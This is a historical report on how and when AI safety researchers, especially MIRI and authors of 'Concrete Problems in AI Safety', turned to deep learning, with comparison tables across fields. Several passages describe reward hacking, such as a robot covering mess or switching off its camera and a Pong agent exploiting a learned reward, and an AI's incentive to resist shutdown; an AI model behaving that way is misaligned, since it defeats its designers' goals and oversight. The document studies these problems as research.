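Soares and Fallenstein compared their task to the early theory of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a theoretical perfect player, which would follow every possible line of play to its end and work backwards to find the best move. No computer could search that far, but the description gave programmers an ideal to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of general intelligence.

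The comparison supports their claim that theory can be useful before a practical design exists. It is weaker evidence that the theory would apply to deep learning. A chess programmer knows which part of the program stands in for the full search, because someone wrote it for that purpose. Nobody assigns such roles to the weights of a large network, so even a perfect theory of good reasoning would not show whether a particular network followed it.

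The agenda also accepted that people might create superintelligence with methods they did not properly understand, but said it was unlikely that anyone could then align it. It used learning to recognise cats in images as an example of how a system might learn human values from data. The agenda therefore reflected knowledge of what machine learning could do, but in 2014 that knowledge did not determine which problems it covered.

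In 2015 MIRI started an online research forum, where a critic complained that it excluded practical work. Someone replied that leaving out the latest AI techniques was essential, because the forum was meant for groundwork that would still hold for smarter-than-human AI. A researcher who was working for MIRI while taking a master's degree in AI explained that a post on whether deep learning could learn human values would be welcome, but not one on how well deep networks did on standard tasks.

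The researcher wanted to start with a safe design that assumed unlimited computing power, and to ask later whether something like deep learning could replace the impossible parts. The researcher argued that Alan Turing had worked out the theory of computing before general-purpose computers existed. The critic answered that Charles Babbage had designed such a machine a century before Turing, and that theory and engineering usually advance together. The critic also expected general AI within 10 to 15 years, which the researcher considered fairly unlikely.

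The forum's rules allowed discussion of deep learning. But evidence from standard tasks had changed the minds of speech and vision researchers, and under these rules people on the forum would have had to follow that evidence elsewhere.

### The machine learning agenda of 2016

In March 2016, while AlphaGo was playing Lee Sedol, people on another forum asked whether MIRI should change course. One wrote that Yudkowsky had probably been wrong to bet against neural networks. Another suggested studying the strengths and weaknesses of modern networks to learn which safety problems these networks would make easier or harder, and asked whether anyone at MIRI was doing this.

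Someone responded by asking what MIRI would do with the answers. MIRI had built its reputation among mathematicians and decision theorists, so neural network researchers had little reason to listen to it, and they were busy working towards the next milestone. MIRI was partly responsible for this obstacle, because it had worked on other things while neural network research was growing.

Two months after the match, MIRI (2016) announced a research programme focused on machine learning. It wrote that recent progress in deep learning suggested that fairly simple approaches inspired by neural networks "can be very powerful and general". In the new programme, unlike in the 2014 agenda, MIRI would assume that future AI would resemble machine learning. Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half of the team, would spend most of their time on the programme for at least a year.

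The programme covered eight research problems. One was how a system could detect that its training examples were ambiguous. For example, if every training picture of a tank shows a cloudy day and every picture without a tank shows a sunny one, a program could learn to recognise either tanks or clouds. When it is given a picture of a tank in sunshine, it should detect the ambiguity and ask a person instead of guessing.

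Another problem was how to stop a system from exploiting edge cases of a concept. A machine trained on 100 burritos might make tiny ones, because they are cheap and technically still burritos. Other problems were how to limit an AI's side effects and how to remove its incentive to prevent people from shutting it down. These problems are much easier to connect to a trained network than Löb's theorem.

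In July, Taylor, Yudkowsky, LaVictoire and Critch set out the problems in "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", which MIRI introduced in *New paper* (2016). In August, MIRI (2016) expected to spend about half of its research effort on the programme. It hoped the work would encourage machine learning researchers to study alignment, and it welcomed "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a research proposal from Google and OpenAI. Even so, MIRI aimed to develop formal models and theoretical tools, and experiments on deep networks were not a major part of the plan.

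### What became of the agenda

By the spring of 2017, staff at MIRI took deep learning even more seriously. They thought it moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier that general AI would arrive before 2035, and they gave more weight to the possibility that it would share features with existing machine learning systems. They cited AlphaGo, whose techniques were no great conceptual advance but had met surprisingly few obstacles when DeepMind applied them on a large scale. MIRI concluded that matching human performance in other areas might take fewer breakthroughs than it had thought.

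The machine learning agenda nevertheless made little progress in 2016. Soares scored each year's progress from 1, for limited, to 5, for sizable. Most work on the agenda aimed either to make AI tolerant of its designers' mistakes or to specify what it should value. He had predicted a 3 for each in 2016, but gave them 1 and 2. He gave a 5 to research from the older agenda on reasoning about mathematical facts not yet proved. These were one person's judgements of his own institute's work, and a new programme could hardly have produced much in its first months. But the scores were low enough to make further investment look unattractive.

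The programme then lost its staff. Future of Life Institute's *MIRI's July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reports that Taylor and LaVictoire had left, that four other researchers had joined, and that MIRI's priorities had shifted somewhat. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) explains that MIRI had reduced its work on the agenda in 2017 because the problems seemed "less obviously tractable" than those on its other agendas. The researchers who had worked on it had moved on to other projects, on good terms.

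MIRI cut back its machine learning agenda in the same year that it came to think general AI was more likely to resemble machine learning. Its staff may have thought that such systems would be too hard to align and that a different kind of AI offered a better chance. That would explain the decision, which looks inconsistent if MIRI's only aim was to prepare for the most likely kind.

Soares (2018) made that view explicit in November, writing in *2018 update our new research directions* that even major progress in making current systems more robust would leave a general AI built on similar principles "too opaque to align in practice". One of MIRI's new directions was to look for an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights used to train neural networks. Like gradient descent, the alternative had to be broadly useful, but people had to be able to understand what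 it produced.

Soares illustrated the danger with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people developed aims of their own, and many use birth control. Gradient descent might likewise produce a system that does well in training but pursues something its makers did not intend. This argument was based on how deep learning systems are trained, even though Soares said that MIRI was not particularly focused on deep neural networks. The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a language popular with mathematically minded programmers, and he did not expect the results to classify pictures of cats any time soon.

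MIRI had decided to keep most new results private because it feared that some might speed up the development of general AI, so outsiders could not judge the work. At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that the new research directions had largely failed.

The most reasonable date for MIRI's recognition of deep learning is May 2016, when it said publicly that deep learning had changed what it should study. That was three years and seven months after AlexNet, two years and five months after the Atari preprint, and two months after the Lee Sedol match. April 2017 is a stricter choice, because by then MIRI had changed both its expectations about general AI and half of its research plan. FHI's recognition is harder to date, but by 2016 its researchers were working with DeepMind on AI that lets people correct it.

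MIRI had not reached a majority date by the end of 2018. At the peak in 2016, about half of its planned research concerned machine learning, and most of that was theory. The research team had about six people, so half meant three, and the departure of two was enough to change the share considerably.

### Bensinger's two bets

In an online exchange in about 2021, a critic claimed that MIRI had bet heavily against deep learning and lost. Bensinger, who handled MIRI's research communications, called this "straightforwardly true in two different ways". First, before the deep learning revolution, Yudkowsky had not expected neural networks to be important. He thought methods that were neither neural networks nor traditional symbolic AI would reach milestones such as mastering Go. Second, MIRI had judged deep learning too hard to align and had tried to find something better.

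AlphaGo showed that Yudkowsky's 2008 forecast about Go was wrong. There was little progress in deep learning to notice in 2008, so he and MIRI failed to notice it only to the extent that they held to the forecast after the results of 2012 and 2013. Mainstream researchers made the same kind of mistake, so the dates when they turned to deep learning are a fair comparison for this part of the charge.

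Someone who had followed every deep learning result since AlexNet could still have decided, as MIRI did, to look for an alternative, because nobody could tell what a trained network was aiming at. More impressive results would make that search more urgent without showing that the networks were safe. MIRI's choice may have been a poor one, but it does not show that MIRI had missed the progress in deep learning.

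The concern about alignment in the 2021 defence was already in the 2014 agenda, and MIRI repeated it in 2016 when asking for donations. *MIRI update and fundraising case* names pessimism about aligning advanced AI without more principled methods as one source of disagreement with the Open Philanthropy Project, a major funder. The concern was therefore not made up later, but it explains less of MIRI's behaviour before 2016. In 2014 MIRI defended its research mainly by saying that it would be useful for almost any kind of AI, rather than by arguing that deep learning was the wrong kind.

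The two mistakes are also connected, because looking for an alternative to deep learning makes sense only if there is time to find one and persuade people to use it. Anyone who underestimated neural networks would probably have overestimated the time available. MIRI's staff had partly corrected this overestimate by 2017, when they shortened their forecasts, but they still chose the more ambitious search.

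Bensinger said MIRI had always thought its search would probably fail, but had considered it worth trying because so much was at stake. That reasoning is coherent, though it means the failure in 2020 can't settle whether the choice was wise. He said MIRI would have lost the bet in a more important sense if deep networks had turned out to be easy to align, and he was as pessimistic about aligning them as ever.

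The critic partly agreed, but thought that an AI would only need to be as aligned as an ordinary person, and that developers could limit a system's power by controlling what it trained on, so that an AI trained only on Atari games would be no threat. Bensinger replied that people could probably align deep networks given enough time, but he doubted that they would have it. Neither disputed that deep learning worked, and they disagreed mainly about how hard the remaining work was.

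Yudkowsky and Soares treat deep learning as the established way to build AI in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe modern AI systems as grown rather than crafted, because engineers design the training process but do not understand the billions of numbers it produces. Much of their case for stopping the development of superintelligence rests on this lack of understanding. They also argue that training a system towards a goal does not guarantee that it will want that goal, and use human evolution as an example, as Soares had in 2018.

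## Safety researchers working in machine learning, 2012 to 2018

MIRI's researchers had worried about AI for years before deep learning succeeded. Its success led a few other people to start worrying, or to worry much more, and they went to work in machine learning.

### A student in Montreal

David Krueger, now a professor of AI in Montreal, was one of them. He describes those years in a serial memoir, *Diary of a "Doomer"* (2026). In late 2012 he was considering applying to graduate school in any of about seven subjects when he started watching Hinton's online course on neural networks. He had heard of deep learning once before, in 2009, when a professor on a summer neuroscience programme gave a five-minute talk on it and concluded that it did not work.

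Hinton's students had just won the ImageNet contest, but Krueger was even more impressed by a network that wrote text one character at a time. Its text rambled but included plausible invented words. He had thought that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and now thought it might take a couple of decades. In a 2023 magazine article, *Facing AI Extinction*, he similarly wrote that before 2012 he had not expected such AI in his lifetime.

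Krueger joined the deep learning group at the University of Montreal as a master's student in 2013. He wondered whether the experts there had good reasons not to fear human extinction, or welcomed AI replacing people. He found that most of them had hardly thought about it. Over drinks, a colleague asked what would happen once AI was superhuman. Krueger answered that it would eat the earth, and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

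In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit in Boston, published an open letter supporting the research topics listed in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015). More than 8,000 people eventually signed the letter. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants, one of which went to Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Duke University.

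Yoshua Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, sent the Montreal group an article criticising the letter. Krueger replied that he mostly agreed with the alarmists, which started an email discussion with 66 replies, 21 of them his and 11 Bengio's. Krueger recalls that Bengio at first blamed such fears on too much science fiction. Bengio soon came to think that a few people should probably study the problem, though he still considered other problems more pressing.

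This account is Krueger's own, written more than a decade later, and he has argued for the importance of AI risk throughout that time. But he reprints the email he sent at the time, so we don't have to rely on his memory for the disagreement itself. His account shows that someone worried about AI could see the importance of deep learning within months of AlexNet, but he had no research programme to give up, so it doesn't show that this was easy for people with established careers. He knew of only one person, Owain Evans, who had entered AI earlier mainly out of concern about extinction.

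In *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer (2016) suggested that his colleagues lacked interest because AI researchers had twice promised too much and lost funding, and had learned to avoid anything that looked like hype. When Bostrom spoke at a large AI conference in Phoenix in 2016, some researchers complained on social media that the invitation gave him undeserved credibility. A member of a later panel got a sympathetic laugh by remarking that the talk had contained no data.

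Researchers had also grown used to AI milestones that had little consequence. The techniques that won at chess, for example, were of little use elsewhere. Conitzer thought deep learning was different because the same techniques had worked on speech, images, Atari games and Go. He added that most AI researchers had dismissed deep learning until it started producing impressive results, so their short-term forecasts were not very reliable either.

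### Steinhardt's essay and Christiano's posts

In 2015 Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student in machine learning, set out his view of AI's risks in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. He asked whether AI deserved as much care as engineers give to a bridge, and whether it needed extra precautions. He thought machine learning did not yet meet even ordinary engineering standards.

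One problem was that a learned model could fail when its inputs changed. Steinhardt cited a program for finding names in text that was 92 percent accurate on one collection but only 58 percent accurate on another that looked similar. Researchers had few ways to predict when this would happen. They also could not easily trace how a model with hundreds of thousands of parameters had reached an answer.

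Steinhardt's main reason for extra precautions was that machines acquire knowledge much more easily than values. A system that has learned a false fact will make wrong predictions and can use those errors to correct itself, but one that has learned the wrong goal may never encounter evidence against it. Programmers still wrote nearly all goals by hand, and Steinhardt wanted research on how systems could learn them from people. But he noted that people often act against their own values, so a system that simply copied their behaviour would learn the wrong goals.

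Steinhardt wrote about machine learning in general. His example of the name-finding program came from a 2006 paper, and AlexNet already had 60 million weights, far more than the models he described. His essay is therefore good evidence that a safety researcher was taking machine learning seriously by 2015, but weaker evidence about deep learning in particular.

In January 2016 Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, urged readers on the forum LessWrong who cared about safety to consider doing AI research themselves. In the discussion, one reader complained that anyone who worked through the books on MIRI's reading list would have no time left to learn practical machine learning. Krakovna advised another to take a broader view than MIRI's, because its work overlapped little with mainstream computer science. She was studying how to interpret neural networks, which she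 thought important "if they become a component of advanced AI", so two months before the Lee Sedol match she still treated their role in advanced AI as uncertain.

Steinhardt had cited three 2015 posts by Paul Christiano, a doctoral student at Berkeley, including one on how to make a capable system useful to the people who run it. Christiano also argued that safety methods have to keep working as systems become more capable. Otherwise, the gap between what people could do safely with machine learning and what they could do efficiently would grow, and careful developers would fall behind careless ones. MIRI took up the argument about this gap in its 2016 agenda.

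In November 2016 Christiano used "prosaic" AI to mean general AI that people might build by extending existing methods, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He argued that nobody would know how to align such a system, and that building it would not necessarily teach them how, though he did not claim that anyone would certainly build one. Researchers could start on the alignment problem at once, because they already had the methods that such a system would extend.

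By then, MIRI's staff also thought that general AI might resemble existing systems, but they came to doubt that anyone could align such a system and looked for an alternative. Christiano treated that possible resemblance as a reason to work on deep learning.

### The five problems of 2016

In June 2016, Steinhardt and Christiano published the best-known safety paper of the period, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with four researchers at Google and OpenAI (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). It defined an accident as harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. The six researchers thought that arguments about superintelligence had often been too speculative to be useful, and proposed to study accidents in modern machine learning instead.

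"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. One problem is negative side effects. A robot rewarded only for cleaning may knock over a vase because going around it takes longer. The designer could subtract points for broken vases, but an office contains too many other things to list.

The designer might then penalise any change to the surroundings. But the robot would also try to stop other people from changing things, since their actions also move the room away from its starting state. A better penalty compares what happens when the robot acts with what would have happened if it had done nothing. Even this can go wrong, because a robot carrying a heavy box will drop it if it suddenly does nothing.

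Another suggestion was to limit the robot's influence over its surroundings, measured by how many different outcomes it can reliably bring about. This would discourage it from carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes gives the robot only two options, pressing it or not, so it counts as very little influence. A robot might also smash a vase to give up the ability to smash it later.

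A second problem was reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what the designer wanted. If the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, it can switch off its camera or cover the mess.

The remaining three problems can arise even when the designer has chosen a suitable goal:

- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone. Its owners could tell it which objects matter, but they don't want to answer a question about every piece of rubbish, so it has to learn from occasional answers.
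- **Safe exploration.** The robot has to experiment to find better ways of mopping, but it must not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** Habits that were safe in the office where the robot trained may be dangerous in a factory. Ideally the robot would recognise that its surroundings had changed and become more cautious.

None of these problems is unique to deep learning, but Amodei and colleagues argued that the trend towards deep reinforcement learning and agents that act in more complicated environments was making them more urgent. A speech recogniser's mistakes usually do limited harm, but a system in direct control of an industrial process may do damage before anyone can step in. They also thought a system might need to be fairly sophisticated to hack its reward dangerously, which could explain why researchers had paid so little attention to the problem.

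Christopher Olah introduced the paper on Google's research blog in a post titled *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. He wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative", and that safety concerns needed a basis in real machine learning research. The paper suggested experiments for each of the five problems, which gave machine learning students something to try.

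Dario Amodei presented the paper a few days later at an AI safety conference that the White House and Carnegie Mellon University organised. According to an attendee's *Notes on the Safety in Artificial Intelligence conference*, Amodei called long-term concerns "extreme versions of accident risk". He thought it was too early to work on them directly, and that the best way to prepare was to make current systems safe. Almost nobody else there seemed to take the long-term risk seriously, though the attendee spoke to only about a dozen people from outside the safety organisations.

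The attendee also thought that the paper was similar in substance to much of MIRI's work but used different language, and that mainstream AI researchers had received it better. The attendee was partly right, since side effects and reward hacking closely resemble problems in MIRI's own 2016 agenda, published at about the same time. But MIRI aimed mainly at theory, while Amodei and colleagues wanted experiments. It also helped the paper's reception that several of them worked at leading laboratories. In his memoir, Krueger credits the paper, along with the first safety workshop at a top machine learning conference, with giving the subject some legitimacy in 2016. He found that other researchers were now polite about it, although most still did not want to discuss whether their own work was dangerous.

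### Learning a goal from comparisons

A year later, Christiano and Amodei, both by then at OpenAI, worked with DeepMind researchers on an experiment on one of these problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), they wanted to train a system to do something that people could recognise but not easily define or demonstrate. For example, it is hard to write a formula for a good backflip, and no person can show a one-legged robot how to do one.

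Deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which makes it impractical for a person to score everything the system does. Christiano and colleagues therefore used two neural networks. The first played a game or controlled a simulated robot, and the second predicted what people would like and gave the first a reward for each step. From time to time, a person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The second network learned from these choices.

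To connect rewards with choices, the researchers added up the predicted rewards for each clip. If clip A has a total of R_A and clip B a total of R_B, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Suppose the totals are 2 for A and 1 for B. The exponentials are about 7.4 and 2.7, so the predicted chance that the person chooses A is about 73 percent. If the person chooses B, training lowers the network's predicted rewards for behaviour like A's and raises them for behaviour like B's. Because people make careless mistakes, the researchers assumed that one answer in ten was random, which lowers the predicted chance of A to about 71 percent.

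"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) trained several copies of its reward network on different samples of people's answers, and mostly asked people about pairs of clips on which the copies disagreed. This was meant to reduce the number of questions needed, but on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

The team first tried the method on tasks that already had a score, which they hid from the system. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true score. Results were more mixed on the seven Atari games from DeepMind's 2013 preprint, with 5,500 comparisons each. The system learned a good deal on most of them but never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than a standard algorithm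 that had access to the score, because people rewarded it for making progress towards overtaking other cars.

The simulated robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. In other tests, a two-legged robot learned to run on one leg, and the Enduro system learned to keep level with other cars instead of passing them. These behaviours had no score, so readers had to judge them from videos. The researchers gave the feedback for these behaviours themselves, whereas for most of the earlier tasks they had hired contractors who knew nothing about the method.

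People had to judge less than 1 percent of what the system did. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons would take about five hours and cost $36 at the American minimum wage, while the computing would cost about $25. Because the two costs were so close, asking for fewer comparisons would not have saved much.

The experiment also produced a small case of reward hacking. In one test, a program with access to the true score compared the clips in place of people, and it made all its comparisons at the start of training. A system trained this way on the tennis-like game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies. The reward network had captured only part of the game's true reward, and the playing network was trained to maximise that part. Collecting comparisons throughout training helped to prevent this, because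 later comparisons could count against the odd behaviour when it appeared.

Safety researchers had predicted this problem in general terms, and here it appeared in a trained network where they could test a remedy. But in the tests where people gave the feedback, they could usually see what mattered in a clip of a second or two. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a system were too capable for people to judge its behaviour, the case that most worried MIRI and Christiano.

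Jan Leike, Krueger and four colleagues built on this work in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which proposed learned rewards as a general way to align agents. The method later spread from games to language. One paper used it to train systems to summarise text, and another used it to make language models follow instructions (both cited in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, 2023). OpenAI used much the same method to train ChatGPT.

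### Too much reinforcement learning?

In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside criticised safety researchers for devoting a very large share of their resources to reinforcement learning until recently. They thought a few early safety researchers had seen reinforcement learning as the most promising route to general AI, and that not many people worked on deep learning as a result. They did not count papers or researchers.

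A reader objected that modern reinforcement learning is a kind of deep learning because it uses many-layered networks. The reply was that people often use "deep learning" to mean the parts of the field without reinforcement learning, such as training a network on labelled images. After AlphaGo, many researchers had expected more from agents, which could learn from cheap simulations without people labelling data. OpenAI had at first concentrated almost entirely on reinforcement learning.

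The reader was right by this report's definition, because the human preferences experiment trained deep networks. The criticism shows at most that these researchers concentrated on one branch of deep learning and neglected others, such as networks that learned from ordinary text. It does not show that they were late to deep learning.

They had understandable reasons for this choice. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on AI's existential risks, describes how people in the 2000s came to picture advanced AI as a rational agent that maximises expected value. Many AI researchers used the same picture. A program that learns to maximise a score was the closest anyone could come to building such an agent in 2016, and unlike an image classifier, it could hack its reward.

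Hendrycks and Woodside also argued that deep learning had repeatedly made older methods obsolete in speech, vision and language, and that reinforcement learning looked ready for a similar change. Safety methods designed for the old systems might then be useless, while datasets and trained researchers would keep their value. Hendrycks had already proposed a broader programme in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), written partly in response to large-scale models. Steinhardt and John Schulman, who had both worked on the 2016 paper, co-wrote it, so some of the people the criticism applied to were already broadening their work.

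The forecast has been only partly right. Large language models did replace small game-playing agents as the systems that most safety researchers study. But learning from human preferences, one of the period's most influential results, became a standard way to train these models, and since 2024 developers have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning.

### Dating this group's turn

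This group's record best supports June 2016 as the recognition date. That month, researchers at leading laboratories and universities published *Concrete Problems*, which said that safety research should address modern machine learning and named deep reinforcement learning as one reason. *Concrete Problems* came three years and eight months after AlexNet and one month after MIRI announced its machine learning programme. A stricter standard could put the date at June 2017, when members of the group published a large experiment on deep networks.

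Krueger had reached his view by the end of 2012, but he was a student writing for no particular audience. Steinhardt's 2015 essay did not single out deep learning. A date by which most of this group had turned to deep learning would mean little, because the group includes only people who worked in machine learning.

The June 2016 date of *Concrete Problems* also differs in kind from the dates for speech and vision, because some of the researchers who wrote it had no older method to abandon. In 2015, for example, Schulman had published the learning algorithm that the 2017 robot experiments used. Deep learning researchers like him were turning to safety, so the date shows when deep learning and safety research publicly came together, not how long anyone took to accept deep learning.

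## The dates side by side

By June 2016 both groups of safety researchers had said publicly that deep learning mattered to their work, about a year after language researchers and a year before symbolic AI researchers. Speech and vision researchers had said so by the end of 2013.

The table labels each entry by the kind of evidence behind it. "Measured" means someone scored a system on a fixed test. "Testified" means people in the field said so publicly at the time. "Estimated" means the entry combines partial counts with people's impressions. Each lag has the label of the less certain of its two dates. Language, symbolic AI and safety researchers had no single decisive result of their own, so the table counts their lags from AlexNet. A cell is empty where there is no date.

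| Group | Deciding result | Recognition date | Majority date | Lag to recognition | Lag to majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Switchboard, August 2011 (measured) | November 2012 (testified) | September 2015 at the latest, acoustic modelling only (testified) | 1.3 years (testified) | At most 4.1 years (testified) |
| Computer vision | AlexNet, October 2012 (measured) | November 2013 (testified) | June 2015 (estimated) | 1.1 years (testified) | 2.7 years (estimated) |
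| Natural language processing | | July 2015 (testified) | Mid-2017 (estimated) | 2.8 years (testified) | 4.7 years (estimated) |
| Symbolic AI | | July 2017 (testified) | | 4.8 years (testified) | |
| Early safety institutes (MIRI) | | May 2016 (testified) | Not by the end of 2018 (estimated) | 3.6 years (testified) | |
| Safety researchers in machine learning | | June 2016 (testified) | | 3.7 years (testified) | |

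After AlexNet, safety researchers took more than three times as long as vision researchers to recognise the shift to deep learning, but about a year less than symbolic researchers.

The first three rows are in the same order that Andrew Ng gave to the AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. Ng had led deep learning teams at Google and Baidu. According to Nesta's *Is AI eating software?*, he said that deep learning had transformed speech recognition first and then computer vision, and that language and robotics were then going through something similar.

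*NLP4NLP+5* (Mariani, Francopoulo and colleagues, 2022) also provides a rough numerical check on the date for speech. It analysed papers from 34 journals and conferences on speech and language, and used a program to forecast how often the 200 most common technical terms would appear each year, based on the previous 18 years of papers. The program's errors suggest that 2012 was a year of big changes, which fits a recognition date in November 2012. These errors cover all 200 terms, so they don't prove that deep learning was the cause, but the program also underestimated the popularity of the term "deep neural network" until 2015.

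All the recognition dates depend on whose statement counts. A stricter reader could date recognition to the 2015 article in Nature for vision researchers, to April 2017 for MIRI, and to the human preferences experiment of June 2017 for safety researchers in machine learning. The lags would then be about 2.6, 4.5 and 4.7 years respectively. Safety researchers would still be behind vision researchers, but by about two years instead of two and a half.

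The majority dates are less certain, and counting words does little to settle them. Mariani and colleagues found that more papers mentioned hidden Markov models than neural networks until 2015, but the speech systems of 2011 already combined the two. In 2020, only 48 percent of papers mentioned neural networks, while 59 percent mentioned embeddings, which by then were usually part of a neural network. Many authors named particular designs such as BERT instead of using the general term. Relying on the phrase "neural network" would therefore put the majority date years too late, as relying on titles would in computer vision.

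The safety dates are when a few people published a statement or a research agenda, so they are comparable to the other fields' recognition dates, not their majority dates. Most language researchers had probably not yet switched to deep learning when *Concrete Problems* appeared in June 2016.

### How the starting point changes the lag

Critics who start from AlexNet and defenders who start from AlphaGo can reach opposite conclusions even if they agree on every date. The table below shows the time from each of six results to Manning's address and to *Concrete Problems*. Manning's address is used as the date when language researchers recognized deep learning.

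| Starting result | Years to Manning's address, July 2015 | Years to *Concrete Problems*, June 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Collobert and Weston's language network, July 2008 | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| AlexNet, October 2012 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Atari preprint, December 2013 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Neural translation network, September 2014 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Atari paper in Nature, February 2015 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| AlphaGo paper in Nature, January 2016 | | 0.4 |

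Safety researchers' lag is 11 months longer than language researchers' when both are measured from the same result. Choosing a later result for both groups shortens the two lags equally, so the gap stays at 11 months. Anyone who claims that safety researchers were no slower has to argue that their lag should be measured from a later result than language researchers' lag.

Each group should arguably have its own starting date, since language researchers could reasonably wait for a strong result in language, and people worried about agents could wait for one with agents. Language researchers lagged the translation network by 0.8 years, while safety researchers lagged the Atari preprint by 2.5 years, about three times as long. Starting from the AlphaGo paper instead would cut the safety researchers' lag to five months and make them look faster than language researchers.

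AlphaGo is hard to defend as a starting point for safety researchers in machine learning, because Steinhardt and Christiano were already writing about the safety of learning systems in 2015. It is a better starting point for MIRI, whose staff cited AlphaGo as a reason for changing their forecasts. But using it assumes that the Atari results had given MIRI no good reason to look at deep learning.

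The Atari preprint is the best starting point for someone who thinks that only agents mattered. Both safety groups lagged it by about two and a half years. AlexNet is a better starting point for asking whether safety researchers were following AI in general, because deep learning had succeeded in both speech and vision by the end of 2012.

The same test gives a negative lag for language. The 2016 translation contest was arguably the deciding result for translation researchers, but Manning had announced the arrival of deep learning a year earlier. The field's leaders had evidently not waited for the strongest evidence, so a group that waited for its own deciding result, such as AlphaGo, was setting a higher standard than language researchers had.

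### Deep learning across computer science

The evidence behind these dates differs from field to field. In *Deep learning, deep change?* (2018), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos of Nesta, a British innovation foundation, applied one method to about 134,000 arXiv papers from every part of computer science. They used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. It produced 28 groups, or topics, and the researchers identified two of them as deep learning, which included terms such as "neural network" and "deep learning".

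Each term has a weight within its topic. A paper's score, S, is the sum of the weights of the topic's terms that appear in its abstract. The researchers counted a paper as deep learning if, for either topic,

S ≥ 0.5 × T_max

where T_max is the largest weight of any single term in the topic. Suppose "neural network" has a weight of 0.8, "deep learning" 0.5 and "hidden layer" 0.1. The threshold is then 0.4. An abstract that mentions deep learning once qualifies, while one that mentions only a hidden layer does not. One important term is enough, so the method can catch a paper that used a neural network only for comparison.

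By this measure, deep learning rose from 3 percent of papers before 2012 to 15 percent afterwards. The rise was similar among the most highly cited papers. Nesta's *Is AI eating software?*, which reports the same team's analysis of a slightly smaller set of papers, puts the share for 2017 alone at almost 20 percent.

That is well short of a majority, but computer science includes subjects such as cryptography and programming languages, where most researchers had little use for deep learning. In Nesta's analysis, the ten subjects that used deep learning most contained a third of all papers and 94.5 percent of the deep learning papers. About 26 percent of papers in those ten subjects were therefore on deep learning, compared with less than 1 percent in the others.

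Vision, sound and language were among the fastest subjects to take up deep learning, followed by robotics, information retrieval and graphics. Klinger and colleagues found that deep learning grew at least somewhat in nearly every subject after 2012.

No more than 10 percent of the papers in the archive's AI section in 2016 and 2017 were on deep learning, so Nesta did not class the section as a high adopter. Many of its papers used symbolic or probabilistic methods, or discussed the social effects of AI. Hao counted abstracts from this same section, so her figures probably understate how far deep learning had spread through AI research as a whole. The low share is also consistent with symbolic AI having no majority date, though the section covers much else.

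Klinger and colleagues list the AI section among the subjects where deep learning papers were concentrated. Those papers could still be a small share of the section if it is large, but the two analyses also used different settings. With a more restrictive definition, Klinger and colleagues counted 1,604 deep learning papers instead of about 15,000. The finding that deep learning grew is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

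The archive is also an uneven sample. It held slightly more than half of the papers from the 2017 NIPS conference, and the proportion may have been higher or lower in other subjects. If deep learning researchers were more likely to post their papers, deep learning's share would look too high. To reduce the number of poor papers, the study included only those that could be matched to a database of published work, which removed about a tenth. Comparing the years before and after 2012 also does not show when each subject changed, so the 3 and 15 percent figures cannot be used to find a recognition date or a majority date.

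Later studies extend the comparison but don't settle those dates. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), by the same three researchers, identified AI papers among 1.84 million papers posted to the archive up to August 2020. Of these AI papers, 94 percent had appeared after 2012 and 60 percent after 2018. Topics typical of vision and language research became more prominent, while the more symbolic topics typical of the archive's AI section became less so. Topics typical of its neural computing section also became less prominent, even though neural networks were spreading, so a subject's growth or decline is a poor guide to the methods its researchers used.

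*Deep Learning in Science* (Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier, 2020) found exponential growth in the use of deep learning across all the sciences, but this is mostly evidence about people who used it as a tool. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared 106,622 papers on vision, language and three other parts of AI from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. Its twelve measures concern citations, collaboration and authors rather than methods.

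### Converts and newcomers

Hao's percentages count converts and newcomers together, and newcomers alone can carry a field past its majority date. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 use deep learning. Five years later, all 1,000 are still using the same methods, but 1,000 newcomers have joined, all of whom use deep learning. The share using deep learning has risen from 10 percent to 55 percent.

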